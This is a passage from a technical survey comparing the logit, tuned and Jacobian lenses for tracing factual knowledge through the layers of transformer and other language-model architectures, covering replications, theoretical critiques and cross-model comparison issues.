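| Add 2 to Paris for France, with a slope of 0 at both values | Rome 0.72 | Paris 0.73 | Rome 0.72 |

The tuned lens gives the model's final answer in every row because an affine map can reproduce each of these updates on the states that occur. The Jacobian lens corrects fully for the swap but never for the constant update. It corrects for the France signal partly or not at all, depending on the local slope.

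### Where the Jacobian lens works, and by what standard

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that none of the three lenses gives meaningful readings in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens is useful from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. The logit lens mostly fails in the early part of that range and begins to catch up with the Jacobian lens from about 62%. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the next token.

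To score the lenses, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then checked whether the concept appeared among a lens's top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens narrowly on two and by a large margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets in which the next token was a full stop or a line break. In one example, the model must identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens had "red" on top from layer 38 onward.

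The order reverses when the lenses are judged by how well they agree with the model's final output. The tuned lens agreed best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens agreed worst, behind even the plain logit lens through most of the network. The researchers regard this low agreement as a strength because they want to expose steps on the way to the answer. That is reasonable for multi-step problems. But for a simple fact such as the capital of Uganda, the next token is the knowledge being looked for, so low agreement is less clearly a strength.

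Interventions gave stronger support for the Jacobian lens. On multi-step prompts, removing a concept's direction changed the output about twice as much when the direction came from this lens as when it came from either of the other two. In three sizes of model, swapping one concept for another also produced the corresponding answer more often with the Jacobian lens. The team that invented the lens ran these tests on prompts it chose for the purpose, so replication by others is important.

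### Attempts to reproduce the results

An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium, posted online in 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. Using 60 prompts that were not used for fitting, it measured how highly each lens ranked, at each layer, the token to which the model finally gave the highest probability. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the token was always between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands at early layers. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were nearly tied at the other. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the actual tokens one to five places ahead, a test that should favor it because it averages over future positions. At one layer of GPT-2 small, it was behind by 8 to 9 nats, so it gave those tokens a probability several thousand times lower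 than the logit lens did.

The implementation appears sound. With the matrix set to the identity, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct numerical estimates to within about one part in a million. Averaging over 150 sequences instead of the original 30 gave much the same result. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the early-layer ranks up to twentyfold but didn't change which lens did better. Subtracting a shared bias towards common words, which had inflated the ranks of both lenses, didn't change which did better either.

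The test provides little evidence about the original claim, however, because it didn't measure whether the lens finds unspoken intermediate concepts. It mainly measured agreement with the model's own next token, where the Anthropic researchers had already reported that their lens does worst. The logit lens also works unusually well on the GPT-2 family, so there was less to correct. The result on future tokens is harder to dismiss, and suggests that what the lens extracts from a small model doesn't predict the words that follow.

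Other attempts on open models have been more favourable. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, tried the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. With the logit lens, "spider" was visible only after layer 26. This agrees with the pattern in Sonnet 4.5, but it comes from a single prompt whose hidden step the author knew in advance. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the method to three models, two of which pass their states through the same layers repeatedly. With the last state as the target, the lens failed on both of these. With a different target, adding or removing the lens's directions changed the models' answers as predicted. The published method therefore does not work on every transformer without changes,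 although a modified version can pass the same causal test.

### Does an average derivative differ from a fitted map?

The usual argument for the Jacobian lens is that the tuned lens only learns correlations, whereas derivatives measure the effect of changing a state. Barez and colleagues draw the distinction in these terms. It is less sharp than it looks, as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show with a result from statistics known as Stein's lemma. In one dimension, let $f(h)$ be the final value that follows from an intermediate value $h$ with density $p$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Integration by parts turns the average slope of $f$ into an expression without derivatives of $f$:

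$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh$$

If $h$ follows a normal distribution, then $p'(h) = -\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line fitted to $f(h)$. The same holds for vectors and matrices. If hidden states were normally distributed, the Jacobian lens would therefore use the same matrix as a regression of the average of present and future final states on the intermediate state. It would then be a fitted map like the tuned lens, but with a different target and no constant term.

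Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from normally distributed. A few coordinates take extreme values, and some activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The last two rows of the table show how non-normality can cause errors, using an extra coordinate that takes only the values +1 and −1. The best-fitting slope is 1 in both rows, but the average derivative is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, where the lens misses the effect completely. Yan and colleagues include an explicit error term for non-normality. On Qwen3-8B, they find that this error and the error from treating curved functions as straight both shrink towards the last layer, which they take to explain why the lens fails in early layers.

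The average Jacobian may also be unlike any of the individual Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues compared the two in four open models, halfway through the network, and found that the average stretched its main directions by amounts unlike those of the individual matrices. They also show that the weight of a direction in the lens is the product of the size of its effect on later states, how constant that effect is over token positions, and how constant it is over contexts. If a direction pushes towards a word in half of all contexts and away from it in the other half, its effects cancel out in the average, however strong they are in each context. This matters for factual recall, because much of what a model holds about Uganda is useful only for prompts that require it. On this account, the lens would favour information that the model handles in the same way across almost all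 positions and contexts.

The choice of positions matters for the same reason. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares models before and after further training, points out that the average combines positions where a model does very different things, and that the Jacobians at some positions are noisy. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Averaging over only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made the lens significantly better at recovering intermediate concepts. The original matrix is therefore one of several reasonable estimates.

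### Reading a state or predicting the next layers

The main objection to fitted maps is that they may add information the current state does not contain. A translator is trained only to match the final output, so it may predict what later layers will compute, and its prediction can be mistaken for the content of the current state. In the third row of the table, for example, the state favours Paris only after a later MLP has acted on the France signal. The tuned lens outputs Paris one or more layers before the model does, because an entry in $A_\ell$ links the extra coordinate to Paris.

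Belrose and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the maps simple. Each translator uses the model's own unembedding instead of learning a new one. In the largest GPT-2, which has states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix for each layer therefore has about 2.6 million entries instead of 80 million. There are also many operations that an affine map can't perform, such as multiplying two signals. If the choice of "Kampala" depends on a later layer multiplying a signal for the country by one for the relation, no affine map of the two signals can reproduce the result on every prompt. The training target also reduces the risk, because a translator learns only from the model's own predictions, while a probe trained on correct answers can learn facts that the model hasn't learned.

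A translator can still anticipate under these restrictions, but less than it could without them. In the toy example, an affine map reproduced the effect of a nonlinear MLP because the signal only ever took two values. The "red" that the tuned lens produced from layer 38 may be an example of anticipation in a real model. The Anthropic researchers suggest that the translator detects early on what kind of word is coming and fills in the most likely word of that kind.

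The causal tests are good evidence against the worry that the lens relies on features the model never uses, but they can't show whether the model has already used a feature when the lens detects it. In the toy example, replacing the France signal with its average value moves both the lens and the model away from Paris. The signal would therefore pass the test used on Pythia 410M, but only because the model uses it later.

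*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the translators' matrices were close to the identity, and nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. The tuned lens matches the final output better in these layers because it has learned which words are common, so a better match there is not evidence that the state holds a particular fact.

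Plausible-looking words are not strong evidence either. In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues projected directions from the weights of a small Pythia model onto the vocabulary and scored how similar in meaning the top words were. As a control, they shuffled the weights to destroy whatever the model had learned. Directions from the shuffled attention matrices scored about 0.12 with the tuned lens and 0.07 with the logit lens, so the tuned lens's translator by itself made meaningless input look more coherent.

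Belrose and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they used the tuned lens to repeat the experiment in which worked examples with wrong answers mislead a model. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the lens was more accurate at a middle layer than the model's final output, which would be impossible if it always reported the final answer early. The tuned lens is therefore best understood as a simple rule for estimating where the computation is heading from the current state alone.

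The layer at which "Kampala" first ranks top then means something different for each lens. With the logit lens, it is where the state has its largest component along the output direction for "Kampala". With the tuned lens, it is where an affine rule can predict from the state that the model will output "Kampala", which may be well before any part of the model has retrieved it. With the Jacobian lens, it is where the state contains something that tends, averaged over many unrelated texts, to make the model output "Kampala" now or later. The Jacobian lens's result also depends on later layers, because their derivatives make up its matrix. None of the three lenses identifies the layer where the model retrieves the fact, and their results should be expected to differ even when all three work as designed.

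### Separate maps for separate models

Fitted maps remove some differences between models that have nothing to do with knowledge. The logit lens gives sensible readings for GPT-2 but mostly repeats the input for BLOOM, so comparing those readings would mainly measure how close each model's middle layers are to output coordinates. With a tuned lens, the predictions from both models approach the final output step by step. Belrose and colleagues also report that perplexities varied less between independently trained models with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

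Each map is also trained on a particular model's outputs and may fit one model better than another. If "Kampala" appears at 40% of the depth in one model and 60% in another, the first may form the answer earlier, or its later layers may be easier for an affine map to imitate. Wider models get larger matrices, which have more freedom to imitate those layers. Belrose and colleagues also varied the training procedure between models. They trained translators on held-out pretraining text where they could get it but used the Pile instead for GPT-2 and BLOOM, and they kept the last layer in place for GPT-Neo but not for Pythia. They had practical reasons for each choice, but any of them could change the layer at which an answer appears.

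Using the same fitting procedure for every model reduces the problem. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* fitted all its lenses on the same 1,000 prompts with the same code, so that differences between models would not come from differences in estimation. The looped models still needed different targets, though, and the same number of prompts may not give equally accurate matrices. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study how uncertainty arises in language models, notes that the matrix is specific to one checkpoint, the saved state of a model at one point in training. Even two versions of the same model would by default get different matrices.

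Differences in vocabulary can also distort comparisons between models. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, and in Anthropic's tests its success fell sharply as the hidden concept grew from one token to four. A name that one model's tokenizer keeps whole and another's splits into pieces would therefore seem better known in the first model, even if both had learned it equally well. The researchers also tried building a direction for a whole word by averaging the states that precede it in many passages. This method's success did not depend on the number of tokens, but it needs a list of words in advance and, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer.

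The most controlled comparison uses one map for both models. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and applied them unchanged to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, together with Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data there was no significant difference. Because both models use the same map, separate fitting can't explain why a fact appears at different depths in each. This works because Vicuna inherited LLaMA's coordinates, a common starting point that independently trained models lack.

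## Which transformer designs allow the projection

Researchers developed the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses mainly on decoder-only models. In these models, one running sum leads from the embedding to the unembedding. Every state along the way therefore has the right length for the output layer, and there is some reason to expect that projecting it will give a sensible result. Other designs interrupt this path. BERT normalizes the sum after every addition, T5 has no such path from its encoder to its output layer, and some recent models run the same layers many times. A projection is often still possible in these designs, but the procedure and the meaning of the result change.

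### Decoder-only models

Here the lens needs no change beyond the choices of normalization and position described earlier. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), a software tool, applies this standard form to recent models.

The lens can run on a model without changes and still be inaccurate. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy it loses even in the 48-layer GPT-2, where it works comparatively well. They used least squares to fit a matrix that predicts the model's final state from the state at an earlier layer, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Up to layer 44, the top word after applying this matrix matched the model's own top word over 20 percentage points more often than the plain lens's top word did.

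Readings from early layers also need care even when they look sensible. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the tuned lens to decoder-only models and found that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the top guesses in early layers, while later layers replace them with rarer words that fit the context. The paper describes the early guesses as statistical, but some may come from the lens rather than the model, as in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5.

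Models trained on many languages raise another problem. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes work by Wendler and colleagues (2024), who used the logit lens on such models and found that middle layers favoured English words and the output language appeared only near the end. If a French prompt asks for the capital of the United Kingdom, a search for "Londres" could miss a middle layer that already ranks "London" first and find only the later layer where the model translates the answer into French.

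### BERT's prediction head

BERT differs from GPT-2 in where it normalizes. Its layers add first and normalize afterwards:

$$x^{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}(x^{\ell} + m^{\ell})$$

For GPT-2, applying the lens after layer $\ell$ is the same as setting the later layers' contributions to zero. This isn't true of BERT, because even if its later blocks added nothing, the state would still go through two normalizations in each remaining layer, each with its own learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$. After layer 6 of a 12-layer model, twelve normalizations remain. If every $\gamma$ were one and every $\beta$ zero, repeating the normalization would have no effect, but with learned values the differences build up. Ignoring $\beta$ and the subtraction of the mean, a coordinate with a $\gamma$ of 1.2 at all twelve would grow about ninefold relative to one with a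 $\gamma$ of 1. Differences in scale between layers are less of a problem in BERT than in GPT-2, however, because every BERT state has just been normalized.

The output layer is different too. Before the unembedding, BERT's prediction head has a further layer of its own:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\left(\mathrm{GELU}(W h + b)\right) + c$$

GELU is a nonlinear function, and $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. During training, the head receives only final-layer states. Applying just $W_U$ to an inner state would skip a step that the model applies even to the final state, so a logit lens for BERT has to use the whole head. The result is also harder to interpret, because the top word matches a nonlinear transformation of the state rather than the state itself.

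In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave BERT complete, unmasked sentences and applied the unmodified head to every position at every layer. In most of the models they tried, the head recovered over 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. From layer 9 of the 12-layer BERT, it reproduced "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" exactly. They also made models deeper by repeating layers without retraining. In ALBERT-large, a BERT variant whose layers all share one set of weights, accuracy was still about 80% at 50 layers. This suggests that each layer changes the states of unmasked tokens only slightly.

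Yom Din and colleagues got the opposite result when they masked one token per sentence and read the hidden state at that position. In the first ten layers of a 24-layer BERT, the head's top word was almost never among the model's final top ten. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by the mask, the model's final predictions are "september" and other months. At layer 12, the head's top words were "cyclist" and "emergencies".

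The difference in the task explains much of this. The head only has to recognize the word at an unmasked position, where it is already in the input, but the model has to work out a masked word from the context. Only working out a masked word resembles recalling a fact, so the 80% is weak evidence about whether inner layers hold the answer to a question. Model size may also matter. The larger BERT was the exception in Kao and colleagues' experiments, and Yom Din and colleagues used that model, so the plain head might do better at masked positions in the smaller BERT.

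A fitted matrix recovers much of what the plain head misses. Placing the least-squares map before the head raised agreement in those ten layers to between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and on whether the word had to match the model's top prediction or any of its top ten. At layer 12 of the surgery example, the top words became "2009", "2008" and "2010", which fit the sentence, although the model's final prediction is a month. Yom Din and colleagues also checked 50 sentences by hand at each of the 25 depths, including the embedding. They judged 85.4% of the top-five words grammatically plausible with the matrix and 52.8% without it. The head therefore fails on early layers at least partly because they use different coordinates from those it expects. But a fitted map, like the tuned lens, can anticipate the result of later layers, so these figures don't show that BERT has reached its prediction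 by layer 3.

### What BERTnesia counted

*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020), an influential early attempt to follow facts through BERT's layers, trained a separate prediction head for each layer of the 12-layer model instead of reusing BERT's own. Each head had the same architecture as BERT's and started from its weights. The heads then learned to predict masked words in WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia with about two million tokens, while BERT's weights stayed fixed. The method predates the tuned lens and is much less restrictive, because each head has about 24 million parameters, including a new unembedding, whereas the tuned lens's affine map has about 0.6 million for states of this size.

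With a head at each layer, Wallat and colleagues could test every layer on LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements with one-token answers. LAMA has four parts. T-REx has 34,017 statements on 41 relations, such as "The capital of Germany is" followed by a mask. Google-RE covers birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. ConceptNet tests common sense ("Rocks are solid"). Squad, the smallest part, has 305 rewritten quiz questions. A layer's answer counted as correct when its head ranked the right token first.

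In the best-known result, intermediate layers contribute 17% to 60% of the total knowledge found. "Total" appears to mean all the questions that at least one layer's head answered correctly, and the percentage is the share of those that the last layer's head got wrong. The published scores for BERT before fine-tuning are an example. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| LAMA part | Correct at the last layer | Correct at any layer | Share of the total that the last layer misses |
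|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 29% | 34% | 15% |
| ConceptNet | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Google-RE | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| Squad | 13% | 20% | 35% |

None of these comes near 60%, so the range must include the fine-tuned versions of BERT that the paper also tests. After fine-tuning on question answering, the last layer answered 6% of T-REx questions and all the layers together answered 15%, so the intermediate layers added 9 of the 15 percentage points, or 60%. For ordinary BERT on T-REx, the intermediate layers add correct answers to about five of every hundred questions asked. The share of answers added by the intermediate layers also doesn't measure how much knowledge their weights store, since the heads only read hidden states.

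The paper's definition of the total is unclear. Its formula takes the score of the best single layer, but its text refers to correct predictions at any layer. Accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer, so the best single layer on average would be the last, and the total could not exceed that layer's score. The published totals are higher, so they must combine answers from different layers in some way. In a longer version of the study, also called *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) explicitly count a fact as known if at least one layer can predict it correctly.

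Counting this way favours the intermediate layers because it gives the model twelve attempts at each question. Suppose one head predicts "London" for every question about a birthplace and another always predicts "Paris". Together they are right about everyone born in either city, though neither uses any information about the person. Some of the correct predictions that the last layer misses are probably lucky guesses of this kind. A fairer baseline would pool the predictions of twelve heads trained on the last layer with different random seeds. The heads may also have learned some facts themselves, since they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of most LAMA questions.

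Individual cases still suggest that some knowledge is easier to recover before the last layer. For "Rocky Balboa was born in", the head at layer 10 gave "Philadelphia", which had dropped to rank 26 by the last layer. About 7% of T-REx relations did better on average at some intermediate layer than at the last. More typically, accuracy rose steeply after layer 8, and for 15% of relations it roughly doubled at the last layer. Fine-tuned versions were nearly the same as the original up to layer 6 and then diverged. BERTnesia is therefore good evidence that testing only the last layer can underestimate the knowledge in a fine-tuned BERT, and weaker evidence that such a test misses a large amount of knowledge in the original.

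### Reading an encoder through its decoder

In an encoder-decoder model, the logit lens works on the decoder, which has its own residual stream. It doesn't work the same way on the encoder, whose states reach the output only through cross-attention.

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, get around this by using the whole decoder as the readout. For a prompt $w$ and encoder layer $i$,

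$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\left(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\right)$$

where $f$ is whatever normalization the model applies to its top encoder layer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the encoder on the prompt and stop after layer $i$.
2. Apply $f$ to the states at all positions.
3. Give these states to the decoder's cross-attention in place of the top layer's.
4. Let the decoder write its output as usual, token by token.

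The method needs no training, and it can handle names with several tokens because it produces a complete answer. But each new token depends on the tokens already generated as well as on the encoder, and once the decoder has begun a name, it may be able to finish it with little further information from the encoder.

The test closest to factual recall used Flan-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, in three sizes with 24 encoder layers each. Langedijk and colleagues asked for the capitals of all 193 member states of the United Nations. With normal capitalization, all three sizes did better from some intermediate encoder layer than from the top one, but with an all-lowercase prompt the top layer was best. They suspect tokenization is responsible, because the tokenizer splits 188 of the country names into pieces when they are in lowercase but only 87 when they are capitalized,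 and the encoder may need more layers to put the pieces together. If so, the layer at which a capital city becomes available depends partly on how the question is capitalized.

The answers did not improve steadily with depth. For Colombia, the middle-sized model's output repeated the question at layers 3 and 8 and was correct at layer 12. The output was a comment that Colombians are very friendly at layer 16, "Buenos Aires" at layer 19, and "bogota" at the top layer.

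In a second experiment, Langedijk and colleagues trained small models with six encoder layers from scratch to find truth values that make a logical formula true. Formulas that only join simple statements with "and" were already solvable from layer 3. For "exactly one of not-d and not-a is true", the layer 3 answer set both variables to false, which makes each part true but the whole formula false. The correct answer appeared at layer 4.

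The other tests covered translation and speech. With NLLB, a translation model, translation quality rose quickly about halfway through the encoder, except for translations into Xhosa and Zulu, the two languages with little training data. An English sentence about a man who appeared on the shopping channel QVC came out at layer 1 as fluent French about pausing a conversation, and at layer 5 as a nearly complete translation. With Whisper, a speech model, the first seven of 24 layers typically produced nothing. In one example, most of the sentence was right from layer 15, but "not in use" came out as "not news" until layer 20. Transcription worked from earlier layers than translation into English.

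### What the encoder holds and what the decoder adds

The DecoderLens shows what the decoder generates when it receives states from an intermediate encoder layer instead of the final one. This output could mislead readers about the encoder in two opposite ways.

The decoder may fail to use information in an earlier layer because it was trained on the top layer's states, and the earlier layer may represent the same content differently. Langedijk and colleagues list this as a limitation and point to the empty and invented outputs from early layers as signs of it. In the logic task, the first two layers gave correct answers less often than random guessing would, partly because the outputs contained variables that weren't in the formula. They also suggest that the poor results for Xhosa and Zulu may come from a decoder that handles unfamiliar input badly. Fluent output doesn't show whether the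 information is missing or the decoder is failing to use it, since the logic decoder still wrote variables and truth values in the right order when they gave it random noise.

The decoder may also contribute knowledge. Suppose the states at encoder layer 12 of Flan-T5 contain only the information that the question asks for Colombia's capital. A decoder whose weights store that the capital is Bogotá could still answer correctly. A correct answer from layer 12 therefore shows that the states contain enough for this decoder to produce "Bogotá", but not necessarily the answer itself. The distinction matters less for transcription, because the words have to come from the audio.

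Comparing layers helps somewhat, since the decoder is the same each time and any change in the output must start with the encoder. But the change may be in the format of the encoder's states rather than their content. The result for capitalized prompts is stronger evidence than most, because an unfamiliar format should make an intermediate layer look worse than the top one, and here it looked better. The information needed to answer was evidently available before the top layer, where some of it had become harder for the decoder to use.

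Two further measurements would narrow down where the fact comes from. Fitting a map from each encoder layer to the top one would reduce the mismatch in format, an approach Langedijk and colleagues mention but did not try. Applying a logit lens to the decoder's layers would show whether "Bogotá" is visible from the first decoder layers or only near the end. An early appearance would be easier to interpret than a late one.

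### Repeated layers in Huginn

Depth-recurrent models run the same layers several times before they predict a token, which gives them more computation without more weights. Lu, Yang and colleagues studied one such model, Huginn-3.5B, in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). It has two opening blocks, four recurrent blocks called R1 to R4, and two closing blocks called the coda. With 16 passes through the recurrent blocks, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

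They read the state after each block with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through the two closing blocks. They tested both on 100 arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", with instructions to answer immediately.

The two lenses gave very different results, and the same pattern recurred on every pass. With the logit lens, many of the top five tokens after R1, R2 and R3 were numbers or minus signs, but almost none were after R4, where typical tokens were "unity" and "friendships". With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens after R4 were numbers, but almost none were after R1 and R2. From the same R1 state, the logit lens gave "5", "3" and "1", while the coda lens gave "answer" and "clarification". The rank of the model's eventual prediction also rose and fell with each pass, whereas nostalgebraist saw it improve gradually in GPT-2.

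Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is different because its output has two uses, as input to R1 on the next pass and as input to the coda after the last one. This also explains why the coda lens is more trustworthy at R4 than elsewhere. If Huginn stopped after the sixth pass, its output would be exactly what the coda lens gives for the sixth R4 state, so the reading needs no assumption about shared coordinates. When the lens is applied after R1 or R2, the coda receives a kind of state it never gets in normal use, much like the decoder in the DecoderLens. The problem with the logit lens at R4 is that it skips two blocks the model always runs between R4 and the unembedding.

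The choice of lens and block can therefore change the conclusion. Someone who read only R4 with the logit lens might infer that Huginn doesn't represent numbers. Lu and colleagues' main question was whether the model works through a calculation in steps. To test this, they used the logit lens on R3 and the coda lens on R4. They took 67 problems that Huginn solved, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and checked whether the intermediate result, 6, rose in the ranking before the final answer, 7. Both rose quickly and together, though they swapped places around the sixth pass in most examples. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is limited evidence against stepwise calculation. The test also covers only arithmetic, so it doesn't show how the model recalls facts.

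Recurrence also makes "depth" ambiguous. Blocks 26 and 30 of Huginn's 68 are both R4, on the sixth and seventh passes, so they use the same weights. A layer number in GPT-2 identifies both a step in the computation and a set of weights that might store a fact, while in Huginn it identifies only the step.

### Diffusion, mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

Diffusion language models start from entirely masked or random text and improve it over a number of steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, all positions go through all the layers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) adapts the logit lens to four of these models and calls this the first such adaptation. At each step and layer, it projects the states onto the vocabulary and records the share of positions where the top token matches the final output.

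DREAM-7B needs the same one-place shift as decoder-only models. MDLM and SEDD, two small models, adjust their normalization to the amount of noise left in the text, so the paper also tests a version of the lens that includes this adjustment. Agreement increased gradually over layers and steps in the small models but jumped at particular layers in the larger DREAM-7B and LLaDA-8B.

An answer now appears at both a particular layer and a particular step. "Kampala" might be visible only in the last layers at step 10 and in much earlier layers at step 50. Agreement may also be high just because the model has already filled in the position. The word is then part of the input at the next step and is easy to recognize, as it was for BERT's head with unmasked text. For factual recall, the readings are useful only at positions that are still masked.

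Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with several, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. The chosen MLPs still add their output to the residual stream, so the logit lens formula applies unchanged, with the same doubts about coordinates as in any decoder-only model. But locating a fact is more complicated because two prompts can use different weights at the same layer.

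Hybrid models alternate attention with state space layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. The projection is possible in principle as long as both kinds of layer add to the same residual stream. A study of a model with only state space layers gives some idea of what the projection might show in a hybrid.

### A contrast from outside transformers

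*Density Field State Space Models* (Shinde, 2026) examines a version of Mamba-2, a state space model, with 48 layers and 1.3 billion parameters. Shinde gave it factual prompts from categories such as capitals, languages and chemical elements. At each layer, a simple classifier assigned each prompt to the category whose average state was nearest to the prompt's state. Shinde also passed the states through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does.

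At layer 3 the classifier was right 94% of the time, but the projection gave fragments such as "dust" and "undle". Subtracting the overall average from each category's average state, to bring out what was distinctive about the category, didn't help at layer 3, where it gave "acerb" and "PDATE" for capitals. By layer 33 the same procedure gave "located" and "situated" for capitals, and "author" and "writer" for writers.

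The 94% refers to the type of question. It doesn't show that the model represented the answers, or even the subjects of the questions, by layer 3. Categories whose prompts all had the same wording, such as continents and currencies, separated almost at once, whereas those with varied wording, such as physics and medicine, hardly separated at any layer. Shinde concludes that the early classification follows the sentence template. The answers appeared much later, if at all. For the capital of France, "Paris" rose in the ranking from about layer 15 and stayed between second and fifth place from layer 35.

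Shinde argues that the early layers work in a space unrelated to the vocabulary, and that this is a different problem from the changing coordinates seen in transformers. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. An affine map fitted to layer 3 might turn the same states into sensible words, and without that test the failure looks much like the logit lens's early failures in GPT-Neo. Shinde also tested only one model, compressed so that most of its weights take one bit each, which made it considerably less accurate. The study does clearly show that a classifier and a projection can disagree completely about the same state when the classifier predicts a category and the projection predicts a word.

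### The designs side by side

In the table, "direct" means the final normalization and output layer with no further change.

| Design | What one can project | Procedure | What a correct word shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Any hidden state | Direct, or with a fitted map | The state already points towards the word, or a simple map can predict it |
| Encoder-only (BERT) | The state at the mask | The full prediction head, after a fitted map or retrained for each layer | A trained readout can get the word from that layer |
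| Encoder-decoder, decoder side | Any decoder state | Direct | The word is available by that decoder layer, whichever side supplied it |
| Encoder-decoder, encoder side | All positions of one encoder layer together | DecoderLens | The layer gives the decoder enough to produce the word |
| Depth-recurrent (Huginn) | The state after each block on each pass | Direct after R1 to R3, coda lens after R4 | After R4, the model would give this word if it stopped there |
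| Diffusion | Any state at each denoising step | Direct, with noise-dependent normalization in some models | The word is available at that layer and step, and may already be in the input |
| Mixture-of-experts | Any hidden state | Direct | The same as for decoder-only models, though the weights used vary by token |
| State space (Mamba-2) | Any hidden state | Direct | The same as for decoder-only models, but early layers were unreadable in the one model Shinde tested |

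## When layer-by-layer readings of two models can be compared

Hidden states may be projectable onto the vocabulary in both models and still give readings that can't be compared. Suppose a lens ranks "Kampala" first from layer 9 onward in model A and from layer 40 onward in model B. The claim that A forms this knowledge earlier depends on four premises.

1. Both tokenizers split the answer in the same way.
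2. The score that decides when the answer has appeared means the same thing in both models.
3. Relative depth is a fair unit for both.
4. The lens is equally faithful to the states of both.

Even if all four hold, the comparison only shows where the answer becomes decodable.

### One token in one vocabulary, two in the other

Suppose model A has a token for "Kampala", while model B's tokenizer splits the name into "Kam" and "pala". At the position of "is", a lens on model B can score only "Kam", whose probability also includes other words that start with it, such as "Kamchatka". At some layer, A gives "Nairobi" 0.25 and "Kampala" 0.15. B gives "Kam" 0.30 and "Nairobi" 0.25, and would continue "Kam" with "pala" half of the time. Both models give the full name a probability of 0.15, but the answer ranks second in A and first in B solely because their tokenizers differ.

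Reading the other pieces of a name as well doesn't solve the problem, because averaging over the pieces makes answers seem to appear at earlier layers in a model that splits more names. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to trace correct answers of one, two and three tokens through four decoder-only models. In the multi-token answers, the first token reached a given rank at a much deeper layer than the tokens after it. This is plausible, since "City" is easy to guess once "New York" is in the input. If the two pieces of "Kampala" appear at layers 30 and 12, their average is 21, although choosing the name took 30 layers.

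*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* avoids the issue by using only answers with one token. Its models read a short family story and then have to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with the right relation. The study left out in-law relations because most of the models split those words into several tokens. In a study of facts, the same restriction would leave mostly well-known names, because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole. Models that share a tokenizer, such as the different sizes of GPT-2, don't need the restriction.

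### What each measure removes

Let $z_\ell(v)$ be the logit that the lens gives token $v$ at layer $\ell$, $p_\ell(v)$ its probability, $a$ the answer and $L$ the last layer. Besides the probability of the answer, $p_\ell(a)$, the usual measures are its rank, its logit difference over a shared set of candidates $C$, the KL divergence to the model's own final output, and the settling layer:

$$\mathrm{rank}_\ell = 1 + \left|\{v : z_\ell(v) > z_\ell(a)\}\right|, \qquad d_\ell = z_\ell(a) - \max_{b \in C,\, b \neq a} z_\ell(b)$$

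$$D_\ell = \sum_v p_L(v)\,\log\frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)}, \qquad s = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{top}_k = \mathrm{top}_L \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

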